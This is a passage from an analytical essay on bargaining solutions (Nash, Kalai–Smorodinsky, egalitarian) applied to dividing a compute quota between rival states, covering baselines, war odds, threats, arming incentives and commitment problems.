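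Gauthier also answers Buchanan's point about power. He imagines masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves will keep serving voluntarily. Once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. An agreement based on coercion may therefore be less stable than Buchanan thinks, but this reply is weaker if the stronger party keeps its weapons.

The proviso is hard to apply to rivals that have shaped each other for decades. B might have built fewer data centres without A as a competitor, or more without A's export controls. The two states would probably dispute that history as much as they dispute the quota.

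Current holdings seem to avoid such speculation, but they aren't automatically neutral. In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a 1905 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers' working hours. He reads the decision as treating the existing distribution of wealth and rights as natural, so that changing it seemed partisan while leaving it alone seemed neutral. Yet property and contract law had helped create that distribution. Similarly, A's 0.5 and B's 0.3 may reflect subsidies, espionage and export controls as well as engineering, so a broker that chooses to use these figures needs to justify that choice.

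### The case for current holdings

That choice is practical because each state can compare the baseline with data centres that already exist, whereas it would have to imagine an unrestrained race or a world without the other state. If inspectors count the chips, each state knows the figures and knows that its rival does too, so they have less to argue about before they negotiate the quota itself.

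Starting from current holdings also makes an agreement easier to accept. In the example, A goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and B from 0.3 to 0.4, so both governments can tell their publics that they gave nothing up. With an equal start, A, the larger user, would get 0.5 and gain nothing. If the broker uses holdings from a past date, neither state can improve its position with new threats or a last-minute build-up.

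The strongest objection is that this baseline turns a temporary lead into a lasting entitlement. B may be small today because it started late, because it showed restraint while A raced ahead, or because A kept chips from it. Using a past date for the baseline keeps states from gaining by building up before these talks, but it can encourage them to build up before the next round. Current holdings may also poorly predict what would happen if a state refused a deal. If B is catching up quickly, it could do better by waiting, and if A can win a race, it will refuse 0.6.

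These considerations support using current holdings as a provisional baseline when the states acquired them without coercing each other and are growing at similar rates. They don't justify using current holdings after a recent seizure, when that baseline would especially favor the side that gained from it.

### When the fallbacks are uncertain

The states may not know what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose the disagreement point is equally likely to be current holdings or the projected race. With linear utilities, A expects 0.725 of the quota whether the broker applies the formula to the average of the two points now or waits to find out which one is correct, so neither state has a reason to stall.

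Uncertainty about a fallback can cause delay when the efficient agreements don't form a straight line. In the same corner problem, suppose B's fallback is 0 and A's is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7. If the states wait to learn A's fallback, the Nash solution gives A a utility of 0.75 or 0.85, for an average of 0.8. If they settle now using A's average fallback of 0.35, A gets only 0.75. A would therefore rather wait, although waiting lowers B's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.6.

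In 1990, the economists Youngsub Chun and William Thomson studied an axiom against such delays, called disagreement point concavity. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes it as requiring that every party weakly prefer settling now, on the basis of expected payoffs, to waiting until the uncertainty is resolved. The egalitarian solution satisfies this axiom. In the corner example, A expects 0.8375 and B expects 0.4875 whether they wait or not.

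Bossert and Peters examine a more pessimistic approach. When there are two possible disagreement points, each party judges a rule by the smaller of its two gains, and no other pair of agreements should raise this worst-case gain for both parties. An efficient rule meets this condition only if a change in the disagreement point never moves the parties' gains in opposite directions. The egalitarian solution meets it because it always gives both parties the same gain. The Nash solution fails if, for example, A's utility is its share of compute, x, and B's is √(1 − x). A and B then gain 0.667 and 0.577 when both would get 0 without an agreement, but 0.300 and 0.673 when a race would leave A at 0.65 and B at −0.45. B's gain is smaller in the first situation and A's is smaller in the second, so a broker could raise both worst cases by giving B slightly more compute in the first and A slightly more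 in the second.

Another axiom that favours the Nash solution requires the chosen outcome to stay the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* uses this as its main axiom, alongside other conditions, to single out the Nash solution without relying on contraction independence. The axiom could matter if the states sign an interim deal that gives each half of its eventual gain. In the running example, the Nash share stays at 0.667 after such a deal, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky share rises from 0.618 to 0.640. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A would therefore have a reason to insist on an interim deal and B a reason to refuse one.

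*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) instead requires that very small random shifts in the disagreement point leave the solution unchanged on average. In the linear quota problem, small errors in the broker's estimates cancel out on average if they are equally likely to favour either state, but systematic errors don't. For example, a broker that has learned about the states mostly from sources friendly to A may overestimate A's fallback every time.

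### What a broker could do about the baseline

A broker can publish its baseline with its proposal, along with a separate estimate of what each state could get by refusing. For example, it could say that it counted gains from current holdings and raised A's share from 0.6 to 0.75 because it expected that A would otherwise choose a race. B could then challenge the forecast without challenging the whole proposal. But publishing the forecast might expose military secrets or encourage A to test it.

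The forecast also can't rely on the states' reports alone. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies bargaining in which each party's fallback is known only to itself. It shows that if the efficient agreements form a straight line, or the fallbacks are independent of each other, a procedure that always reaches an efficient outcome can't make a party's expected utility depend on its fallback. A broker designed to reward a strong fallback therefore needs outside evidence of it, or some worthwhile deals will fail. Holdings that inspectors can count have the further advantage of providing such evidence.

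Reporting the result under several baselines would show the states how much of their disagreement comes from the starting point. In the linear example, the broker could report 0.5, 0.6 and 0.85 and explain which assumptions lead to each. Averaging them would hide the choice of baselines without removing it, since the average is 0.65 with all three but 0.725 without the equal start.

One could also try to avoid choosing a reference point. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) selects the agreement and the reference point together, as the pair of feasible outcomes that maximizes the product of the two states' gains from the reference point to the agreement. In the simplest quota problem, this makes the reference point (0, 0) and gives each state half. But if the feasible outcomes also include a disaster that would leave A at −0.2 and B at −1, the disaster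 becomes the reference point and A's share rises to 0.9. The rule has no arbitrary baseline, but it gives B less because of the disaster, even if neither state intends it.

Letting the states negotiate the baseline might give it more legitimacy. But if they already know the formula and the quota, they will in effect be negotiating the quota, since each 0.1 that A adds to its baseline gains it 0.05 of the quota. They would also need to know what happens if they can't agree on a baseline. Vartiainen notes that Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal analysed a procedure in which the parties choose the disagreement point non-cooperatively, under an arbitration rule fixed in advance, and found that it has a unique equilibrium outcome. That makes the result predictable, but a state with stronger threats may still do better.

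The states would be more likely to agree on a general rule before they know whom it will favour. They could decide, for instance, that every future quota will start from average verified use over the previous five years. A state that leads in chips today might trail in energy or another resource covered by a later quota, so each state would have some reason to choose a rule it could accept whether it leads or trails. This works less well if one state expects to lead in everything.

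## Expected war outcomes as the disagreement point

When talks between armed rivals fail, either side can go to war. Each state will compare a broker's proposal with what it expects to gain or lose by fighting, so the expected outcome of a war is an obvious candidate for the disagreement point.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they could agree in advance on the outcome they expect and avoid the cost of war. In his model, A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory or, here, the compute quota. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs them cA and cB respectively, as fractions of the prize's value. With linear utilities, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

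A prefers any share above p − cA to war, and B prefers any division in which A gets less than p + cB. The bargaining range between these limits has width cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so if fighting costs anything, some agreement is better for both. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each of them more than $30. The range is wider if they dislike gambles.

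The result depends on three assumptions: that there is a true probability of victory, that neither state likes gambling with its survival, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon considers all three fairly undemanding. He thinks few leaders have enjoyed such gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception.

### War odds as a baseline

The surplus from a peaceful deal is the cost of the war that the states avoid. If they share it equally, A gets its war value plus half the surplus:

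x = (p − cA) + (cA + cB)/2 = p + (cB − cA)/2.

As with the earlier baselines, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions agree on this when utilities are linear, provided the whole bargaining range lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 and war would cost each state 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and A gets 0.7. Now suppose A is just as likely to win, but war would cost A only 0.05 and B 0.25, perhaps because B's cities lie closer to the front. The range then runs from 0.65 to 0.95, and A gets 0.8. B's share falls by a tenth of the quota because of the change in war costs, even though its chance of winning is the same.

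A broker could instead propose an equal split and adjust it only if a state would get less than it expects from war. In the first case, A would refuse 0.5 because war is worth 0.6 to it, so the broker raises A's share to 0.6. In the second case, A gets 0.65. B's costs no longer affect the result.

The argument for considering war odds is that a state has no reason to sign a deal worse than fighting. If the broker offered A half the quota in the first case, A would go to war, and B would expect to end up with 0.2 instead of the 0.4 it would keep if A were offered 0.6. But this argument only justifies raising A's share from 0.5 to 0.6. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 is the broker's own choice, and it turns A's ability to win a war into a claim on the benefits of avoiding one. It also gives weight to the use of force, which the UN Charter forbids states even to threaten.

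A could object that it gains nothing from peace under the floor rule, which gives it exactly what it could expect from fighting and leaves B the entire surplus of 0.2, even though peace requires the consent of both. This objection has some force if A would be defending itself in the war, but much less if A would be starting it.

The floor doesn't remove the reward for strength either. Once it binds, A's share still rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 added to p, as under the baseline formula, but A no longer gains from making war more painful for B. Another procedure can count strength twice. Esteban and Sákovics, who use the example of siblings settling an inheritance through repeated partial agreements, show that in linear problems with proportional fallbacks, their procedure gives the same result as a weighted Nash solution with weights in the same ratio as the fallbacks. In the first case that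 ratio is 3 to 1, so A would get 0.75.

When war would be catastrophic for both states, a small relative difference in their costs can greatly change the formula's result. Suppose nuclear war would cost A ten times the value of the quota and B eleven times. With p at 0.7, the formula gives A 1.2 quotas, so under the Nash solution A gets the whole quota. If the two costs are reversed, A gets 0.2. Nobody could estimate such costs accurately enough to justify either result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less sensitive to these costs. It gives A 0.53 in the first case, because each state would accept even nothing to avoid such a war, so the best outcome either could get is the whole quota.

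Failed talks also don't usually lead to war. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao 2026) reports that 17% of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war, while about a quarter involved no violence. Suppose a breakdown had a 17% chance of leading to the war in the first case, and otherwise left in place an existing arrangement worth 0.62 to A and 0.34 to B. The formula would then give A 0.65 instead of 0.7. The 17% figure may be too high for an ordinary negotiation, since it covers only disputes that had already become crises.

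### Choosing threats

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed kind of war. Under the theory of binding threats in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each state would instead choose which kind of war to threaten, based on how the threat would affect its share of the final agreement.

When utilities are linear, A's share depends only on how far its fallback exceeds B's. Any change of threat that raises one party's share lowers the other's by the same amount, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game with a definite solution, even though both parties benefit from reaching a deal.

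Suppose each state can threaten either the limited war of the first case or a total war. If A escalates, its costs rise by 0.05 and B's by 0.25. If B escalates, its costs rise by 0.1 and A's by 0.2. The table gives A's share of the quota for each pair of threats.

| | B threatens limited war | B threatens total war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A threatens limited war | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A threatens total war | 0.80 | 0.75 |

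Each state does better with the larger threat, whatever the other does, because a threat helps the state that makes it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Both states therefore threaten total war, and A gets 0.75. The threats changed A's share by only 0.05 but quadrupled the total loss from a breakdown, from 0.2 to 0.8. This does no harm in Nash's model, because the parties always reach a deal, but real talks sometimes fail.

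States also find it hard to make such threats binding. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives the theory a firmer foundation and extends it to repeated games with contracts, where threats are much easier to enforce. Rival states interact repeatedly but lack enforceable contracts.

A broker can keep threats from shifting its baseline by fixing that baseline before it hears any. It is less clear whether a formula could resist threats by itself. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post for AI alignment researchers, Diffractor proposes some kinder ways to set the baseline but asks readers to treat the problem as open.

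### Rules that reward arming

States pay for weapons even if they never fight, whereas a threat costs nothing unless someone carries it out. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties that each divide their resources between guns and productive labour. More guns raise a party's chance of winning a contested piece of land but leave less labour to work the land. The parties then divide the land peacefully, by a rule they know in advance. Guns therefore change the disagreement point and shrink the set of feasible outcomes, which stays fixed in Nash's model of threats.

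They compared the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions with the equal-sacrifice solution, under which each party falls short of its best acceptable outcome by the same amount. When the parties are identical, each gets half the land under every rule, so any guns they buy are wasted. The parties buy the most guns under the egalitarian solution, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Under the egalitarian solution, a party that arms gets the whole benefit of its stronger fallback, while both parties bear the loss of surplus. Under equal sacrifice, fallbacks matter only through their effect on each party's best acceptable outcome.

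In the quota example, suppose two equal states each expect to win a war with probability 0.5, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1. Every rule gives A half the quota. Now suppose A arms until its probability of winning is 0.6. The table shows A's new share under each rule, ignoring what A spent on weapons.

| Rule | Both utilities linear | Both utilities are the square root of the share |
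| --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian | 0.6 | 0.640 |
| Nash | 0.6 | 0.598 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.6 | 0.594 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.6 | 0.562 |
| Equal split with war as a floor | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Anbarci and colleagues didn't analyse the Nash solution mathematically, but in their simulations it also resembled Kalai–Smorodinsky. The first column shows that their ranking depends on diminishing returns. When utilities are linear, replacing one of these four formulas with another does nothing to discourage arming, but changing the baseline does. If the expected war outcome is only a floor, A gains nothing from arming until its chance of winning passes 0.6.

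In numerical tests, the ranking held when the parties differed moderately. When they differed greatly, sometimes no rule was better for both, but neither the egalitarian nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was ever the best for both. The researchers conclude that norms against threats can have real effects. If diplomats' habit of denouncing threats makes settlements less sensitive to military strength, both sides have less reason to arm, even though the diplomats may look hypocritical while their governments buy weapons.

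*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade to this model and finds that when the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or the egalitarian rule can support peace without arming, whereas the Nash solution always leads to some arming. When the gains are small, every rule leads to some arming. A broker therefore can't assume that one formula restrains military spending in every case.

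### When peace talks encourage militarisation

Making war less likely can also encourage arming. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies two states that arm in secret. Each decides whether to buy weapons that would make it strong, and then they bargain over a prize. Because neither knows the other's strength, two strong states can both hold out for a large share and end up fighting. The risk of such a war deters them from arming.

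For any given level of arming, direct talks make war less likely, because two strong states that first tell each other how strong they are can sometimes agree to split the prize. But talks also make arming safer, so more states arm. When the cost of arming is moderate and strength gives a large enough advantage, the extra arming outweighs the benefit of talks, and war becomes more likely overall.

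Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a strong state beats a weak one three times in four, and arming costs 0.06. The next table applies their formulas to this case, assuming that direct talks let two strong states settle one time in nine.

| Procedure | Chance that each state arms | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No talks | 40% | 16% |
| Direct talks | 45% | 18% |
| Confidential mediator | 36% | 11% |

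If arming had stayed at 40%, direct talks would have cut the chance of war to 14%.

The mediator has no army, no money and no information of its own. It hears from each state privately and then proposes a settlement. When one state is strong and the other weak, it usually proposes 0.6 for the strong one, but one time in ten it proposes an equal split. A strong state offered an equal split can't tell whether its rival is weak or also strong, so it is willing to accept. Weak states do better than in direct talks, while strong states get on average exactly what they could expect from fighting. The mediator holds strong states to that amount only to make honest reports worthwhile, but the same policy keeps the reward for arming as low as any mediator without money or outside information could make it.

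The mediator must also be able to walk away. In the example, the mediator abandons the talks and lets the states fight more than four times in five when both report that they are strong. Otherwise a weak state could claim to be strong at little risk. Gianluca Esposito, an experienced mediator at the Council of Europe, told Meirowitz and colleagues that mediators need a credible threat to quit. An AI broker might keep this commitment more easily than a diplomat if both states could inspect its code. But its operators would face enormous pressure to override it if a war were about to start.

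The model assumes that states can hide what they have built. The researchers leave open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming. This matters for a compute quota, which would probably depend on inspections.

### Estimating the odds

To use any of these rules, a broker needs a value for p, and political scientists have had little success in predicting who wins. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, the usual measure of two states' relative military strength, and found that it predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes hardly better than guessing. They applied machine learning to the same data and built a score that improves on guessing by about ten times as much, though that may still be a modest improvement. Their result suggests that a capable AI system could improve on the usual methods.

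Forecasts of individual battles have a similar record. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, a review by the political scientist Stephen Biddle found no empirical confirmation for the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, or for Lanchester's equations, which calculate losses from the size and firepower of the two forces. Predictions based on how armies use their forces have also done poorly. Lindley and Schildkraut add that states have kept starting wars at a steady rate while winning a smaller share of them, which they take as evidence of growing miscalculation.

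Any error in p shifts the baseline formula's proposal by the same amount, so a broker that overestimates A's chances by 0.1 gives A 0.1 too much. The proposal stays inside the true bargaining range as long as the error is smaller than half the total cost of the war. If the war would cost each state 0.1, the broker can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. With the same costs, if the broker believes p is 0.7 but the true figure is 0.55, the true range runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and a B that knows this will reject a proposal of 0.7.

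This gives the baseline formula an advantage unrelated to fairness, because a proposal in the middle of the range is the safest when the odds are uncertain. The floor rule puts its proposal at the edge. If A's chance of winning is 0.72 instead of 0.7, war is worth 0.62 to A, and A will reject 0.6. A broker that uses war as a floor therefore needs a margin for error that grows with its uncertainty. If its estimate of A's chance could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the broker would have to offer A 0.7 to be sure of its consent, which is what the baseline formula already gives A.

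### Conflicting estimates in good faith

The states may also honestly disagree about the odds. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.4, for a total of 1.15. If war would cost each side 0.1, A insists on at least 0.65 of the quota and B on at least 0.3, which leaves a range only 0.05 wide. If the estimates rise to 0.8 and 0.45, the states demand 0.7 and 0.35, which is more than the whole quota. In general, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 1 plus the total cost of the war. In Fearon's $100 example, two people who are each certain of winning will both demand $80.

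Such optimism seems to be common. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that the bias was consistent between civilians and military officers, and between American and foreign officials. The judgments covered many subjects, including the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, so they don't show how far officials overrate their own armies.

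Fearon distinguishes disagreements by whether they come from emotional bias, the complexity of war or private information. By the strict standard he adopts from the economist John Harsanyi, which governments plainly don't meet, only private information can make fully rational states disagree. Two rational analysts with the same facts should reach the same probability. In a related result, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such analysts can't have different estimates if each knows the other's estimate and that both are rational, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit.

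The distinction helps a broker because each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy. If the states have different facts, the broker can collect those facts in confidence and give both sides a better estimate, provided the states report honestly. If they interpret the same facts differently, it can run the same simulations for both and show which assumptions they disagree on. Overconfidence may be the easiest to reduce, since two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgments.

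New weapons make it harder for rival states to agree on the expected outcome of a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems. He argues that the two sides' estimates of their chances of victory would diverge because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new and each side would analyse information differently. The first two reasons apply equally to rival states that depend on AI for their defence.

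It can be hard for outsiders to tell what the parties disagree about. *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Volodymyr Zelenskyy was ready to freeze the war along the current front line, and warned that Russia would lose a million troops taking the further 6,000 square kilometres it wanted. Earlier that month, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that US and European intelligence agencies expected Vladimir Putin to keep fighting at least until the end of winter. Putin may expect to lose fewer troops, may value the land more, or may be holding out for better terms. A broker would need to know which before it could put numbers into the formula.

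If the estimates still differ, the broker has to decide whose to use. It could calculate each state's fallback from that state's own estimate. With estimates of 0.75 and 0.4, this gives A 0.675, in the middle of the narrow range that both would accept. But a state that overrates its chances then gets a larger share. The broker could instead use its own forecast, which treats the states more evenly but may produce a proposal that one of them rejects. For example, if the broker's best estimate of p were 0.6, the formula would give A 0.6, and A would refuse because it still expects 0.65 from a war.

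## Shifting power and whether an agreement lasts

Two states can agree exactly on each side's odds of winning a war and still fight one because of a commitment problem, which arises when a state can't bind itself to keep an agreement that it will later want to break. A state that expects to be stronger next year may promise to keep today's terms, but nothing stops it from demanding better ones once it has grown.

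Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that research on war had focused too much on poor information. When Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain learned more about Hitler's aims and so became less willing to accommodate him. A broker that pooled the two sides' intelligence wouldn't have prevented the war that followed.

Rapid progress in AI could make such problems more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, and warns that an AI race would raise fears of a shifting balance of power.

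### A deal that the rising state would reopen

Suppose the compute quota is worth 1 in each of two periods, and both states value the periods equally. The winner of a war in either period owns the quota from then on, and each state suffers a one-time loss of 0.1 from the fighting. A would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.4 in the second, because B is growing faster.

If A fights now, it expects 0.7 of both periods' quotas minus the cost of the war, which comes to 1.3. B expects 0.5 from the same war. A war in the second period would be worth 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B. The table shows the total each state would get under three agreements if both kept to the terms.

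| Agreement | A's share now | A's share later | A's total | B's total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputed each period | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | A fights now |
| Fixed share | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | B would break it later |
| More for A at the start | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | holds |

The first agreement uses the formula from the previous section, which gives A a share equal to its chance of winning when war would harm both states equally. The fixed share looks better for A, but B would get only 0.3 in the second period and could get 0.5 by fighting. So A can expect to keep at most 0.5 in that period, for a total of 1.2, and it fights now.

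The third agreement gives A exactly what it expects from war, so a slightly larger first share would make A strictly prefer peace. B has no reason to break the agreement later, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it would get from fighting.

Now suppose A's chance of winning falls to 0.1 instead of 0.4. B could get 0.8 from a war in the second period, so it would let A keep at most 0.2. Even if A took the whole quota in the first period, its total would be 1.2, less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting now. No agreement holds, although a fixed share of 0.7 for A would leave both states better off than war. B loses from being free to break promises, because it gets 0.5 from the war and would have got 0.6 from the fixed share.

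Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that war follows when the rising state's payoff from fighting grows by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. In the example, the surplus is 0.2, the total cost of a war. B's payoff from war rises by 0.3 if A's chance of winning falls to 0.1, but doesn't change if A's chance is 0.4. War follows if A's chance falls below 0.2.

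The two-period model makes peace look easier than it is, because B can hand over half of everything at stake in the first period. In the version with no final period, the current quota is worth little compared with all the later ones. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and the states are patient, a drop of just over 0.11 in A's chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

An advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and either state would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first. Each then expects 0.52 of the prize from attacking first, and no division gives both that much. A state that keeps negotiating also gives the other a chance to strike first.

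Powell also argues that disputes over things the parties can't divide are problems of commitment. Two states could draw lots for a city, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but the loser might refuse to hand the city over. A broker that proposes a lottery therefore needs some reason to think the loser will accept the result.

### What today's positions leave out

A broker that computes only from today's positions would propose 0.7 for A in the two-period example, and A would attack. The broker should apply its formula to both periods together. The fallbacks are then 1.3 for A and 0.5 for B, and dividing the surplus equally gives A a total of 1.4 and B 0.6. The feasible set should include only agreements that each state would still prefer to war at every later date. Giving A 0.9 now and 0.5 later just meets this condition, while giving A 0.7 in both periods produces the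 same totals but does not meet it.

B could reasonably complain that it gets only 0.1 of the quota now, when its current odds would give it 0.3, and that it is giving up the difference to keep A from attacking. The complaint is strong if all B has done is grow. But a broker that ignored the risk of a preventive war would propose a division that A rejects, which would leave B worse off.

The calculation should also include the cost of keeping the peace. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that paying to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. If A received a share of 0.7 but had to spend 0.15 on deterring B, peace would be worth 0.55 to A in a single period, less than the 0.6 it would get from war. An agreement that let both states spend less on weapons might therefore last longer than one with a fairer split.

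A government can also face a commitment problem at home. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize and A would win with probability 0.7, so A as a country prefers any share above 0.56 to war. A's ruling faction gets four-fifths of the country's resources while in power and one-fifth otherwise. It has an even chance of keeping power under a peace deal, but a 90% chance if it wins a war. Under Powell's model, these numbers mean the faction needs a share of 0.83 to prefer peace, but B will concede at most 0.76. The opposition would compensate the faction for staying at peace, but it can't bind itself to do so after taking office.

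### Dividing something that creates power

So far A's decline has come from outside the agreement. A compute quota could also change the balance, since a state with more compute might train better systems for war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this kind of bargaining with territory. In each period, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. Each state's odds of winning that war depend on the division in the previous period, so an agreement in one period determines the disagreement point in the next.

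Fearon proves that, as long as the odds change smoothly with the division, the second state doesn't fight immediately, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The proposer asks each time for only as much as the second state would rather give up than fight over, so the second state's holdings shrink gradually.

Where this process ends depends on how much the resource affects the odds. Suppose A makes the proposals, both states value the next period 90% as much as the present one, and a war would harm B as much as losing one period's whole quota. Fearon's formulas then give the following results.

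| Effect of another 0.1 of the quota on A's chance of winning | Long-run result |
| --- | --- |
| Rises by 0.05 | A's share moves towards 0.7 from almost any starting point |
| Rises by 0.1 | A gains 0.01 each period until B has nothing |
| Rises by 0.2 | A takes everything if it starts above 0.4; B ends up with about 0.9 if A starts below 0.4 |

The figures favour A because it makes all the offers, but the pattern holds for many other procedures. Divisions tend to settle near the middle when the resource has little effect on the odds, and an initially larger state tends to absorb its rival when the effect is strong.

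A broker's carefully computed opening split of compute may therefore hardly matter. In the first row, the opening split affects how quickly the states reach 0.7 but not where they end up. In the last row, a tiny difference in the opening split around 0.4 determines which state ends up with nearly everything. Weakening the link between compute and military strength, for instance by restricting what the states may train, would probably do more good than refining the shares.

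War becomes possible again when the odds of winning jump at a particular division. Fearon gives the example of a river or mountain range that gives whoever controls both sides a military advantage. The equivalent for compute might be an amount just large enough to train a system that can disable the other state's defences. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can cause a war between very patient states. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss. If war instead destroys a tenth of all future benefits, the jump has to be at least 0.11 to cause a war.

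### Agreeing before or after the uncertainty is resolved

States rarely know who will gain from a new technology. This uncertainty can help them agree, because each can make concessions in futures where they matter less to it in return for gains in futures where they matter most.

Suppose a coin toss will decide which state can make better use of the quota. On a common scale, the whole quota will be worth 2 to the winner and 1 to the loser. Both utilities are linear, and both states get nothing without a deal. If the broker waits for the toss, the Nash solution gives each state half the quota. The winner then gets a utility of 1 and the loser 0.5, so each state expects 0.75 before the toss. If they agree before the toss, they can plan to give the whole quota to the winner, and each expects 1. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all choose this plan if applied before the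 toss, but divide the quota between the states if applied after it.

The utilitarian solution gives the winner everything in both cases. It satisfies the axiom that timing should never matter, from Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) finds that, for two parties, the efficient rules that satisfy this axiom are the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

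A weaker requirement would let timing affect the outcome as long as no party expects to gain by waiting. Myerson shows that an efficient rule satisfying contraction independence can meet this requirement only if it is utilitarian or egalitarian. The Nash solution is neither, so it sometimes gives a state a reason to stall. Suppose the toss decides between an ordinary linear quota problem and a single joint project worth 1 to A and 0.2 to B. If the states wait for the toss, the Nash solution gives A an expected utility of 0.75 and B 0.35. If they settle before it, each gets 0.55, so A would rather wait.

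In *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018), Baris replaces contraction independence with a weaker version of Myerson's timing condition and obtains the relative utilitarian solution. Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, this solution is efficient when judged before the uncertainty is resolved. Peitler explains that the condition amounts to consistency over time, meaning that an arbitrator who plans for each possible case should still want to follow the plan when one of them occurs.

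The losing state may not want to follow the plan, even if the arbitrator does. Under the utilitarian plan, the state that loses the toss gets nothing, so it would refuse to go through with the plan if it had any fallback. A rule that gives the same answer before and after the toss has little advantage when states can't commit themselves to that answer.

The same difficulty affects proposals for early deals about the period after advanced AI. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each power's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so multiplying its resources by ten always adds the same amount of utility. Each power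 would therefore value the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

In this example, the surplus is what remains after each power receives the guaranteed amount that it values as much as the race. The surplus is 98% of all resources at even odds, 60% when one power has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when it has a 99% chance. New information can move the odds in either direction, but on average it reduces the surplus. If the two powers always divide the surplus the same way, the leader may prefer to wait. Forethought replies that the trailing power can offer the leader a larger share of today's surplus and still be better off.

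Both powers would lose by waiting under the Nash solution too. Suppose they know that the odds will soon move to 90–10, and each is equally likely to be ahead. An agreement now gives each 5,000 units. If they wait, the solution gives the leader about 8,850 and the other about 1,150. Before knowing which will lead, each would accept a guaranteed 3,200 in place of that gamble.

These figures hold only if both powers keep the deal. Once one of them is confident of taking all 10,000 units, it has a strong reason to abandon an agreement that gives it 5,000, and the threat of sanctions or a bad reputation is unlikely to stop it. Forethought considers early deals between major powers the most promising kind but the hardest to achieve, and is unsure whether anyone could enforce them, though more hopeful than not.

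### Terms that could hold

Compensating the declining state, A, early requires the least trust, because A has the benefit before B becomes strong enough to take it back. When A's chance of winning will fall to 0.1, the first period's quota is not enough, but B could add something else it owns. An extra 0.1 would bring A's total to the 1.3 it expects from war and leave B with 0.7. Giving A compute could also slow its decline, but only if the extra compute makes A stronger.

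B could also agree to rise more slowly. If it accepted limits that kept A's chance in the second period at 0.2 instead of 0.1, A could have the whole first quota and 0.3 of the second. B would get 0.7 overall, 0.2 more than it expects from the war that its faster growth would cause. This works only if inspectors can detect a secret build-up, since B would still gain from cheating.

Limits that change in small steps are safer than ones that change all at once. Fearon finds that when states can transfer a resource only in lumps, a patient state may fight rather than give up even the smallest lump. Small steps don't help if a tiny change in compute shifts power greatly.

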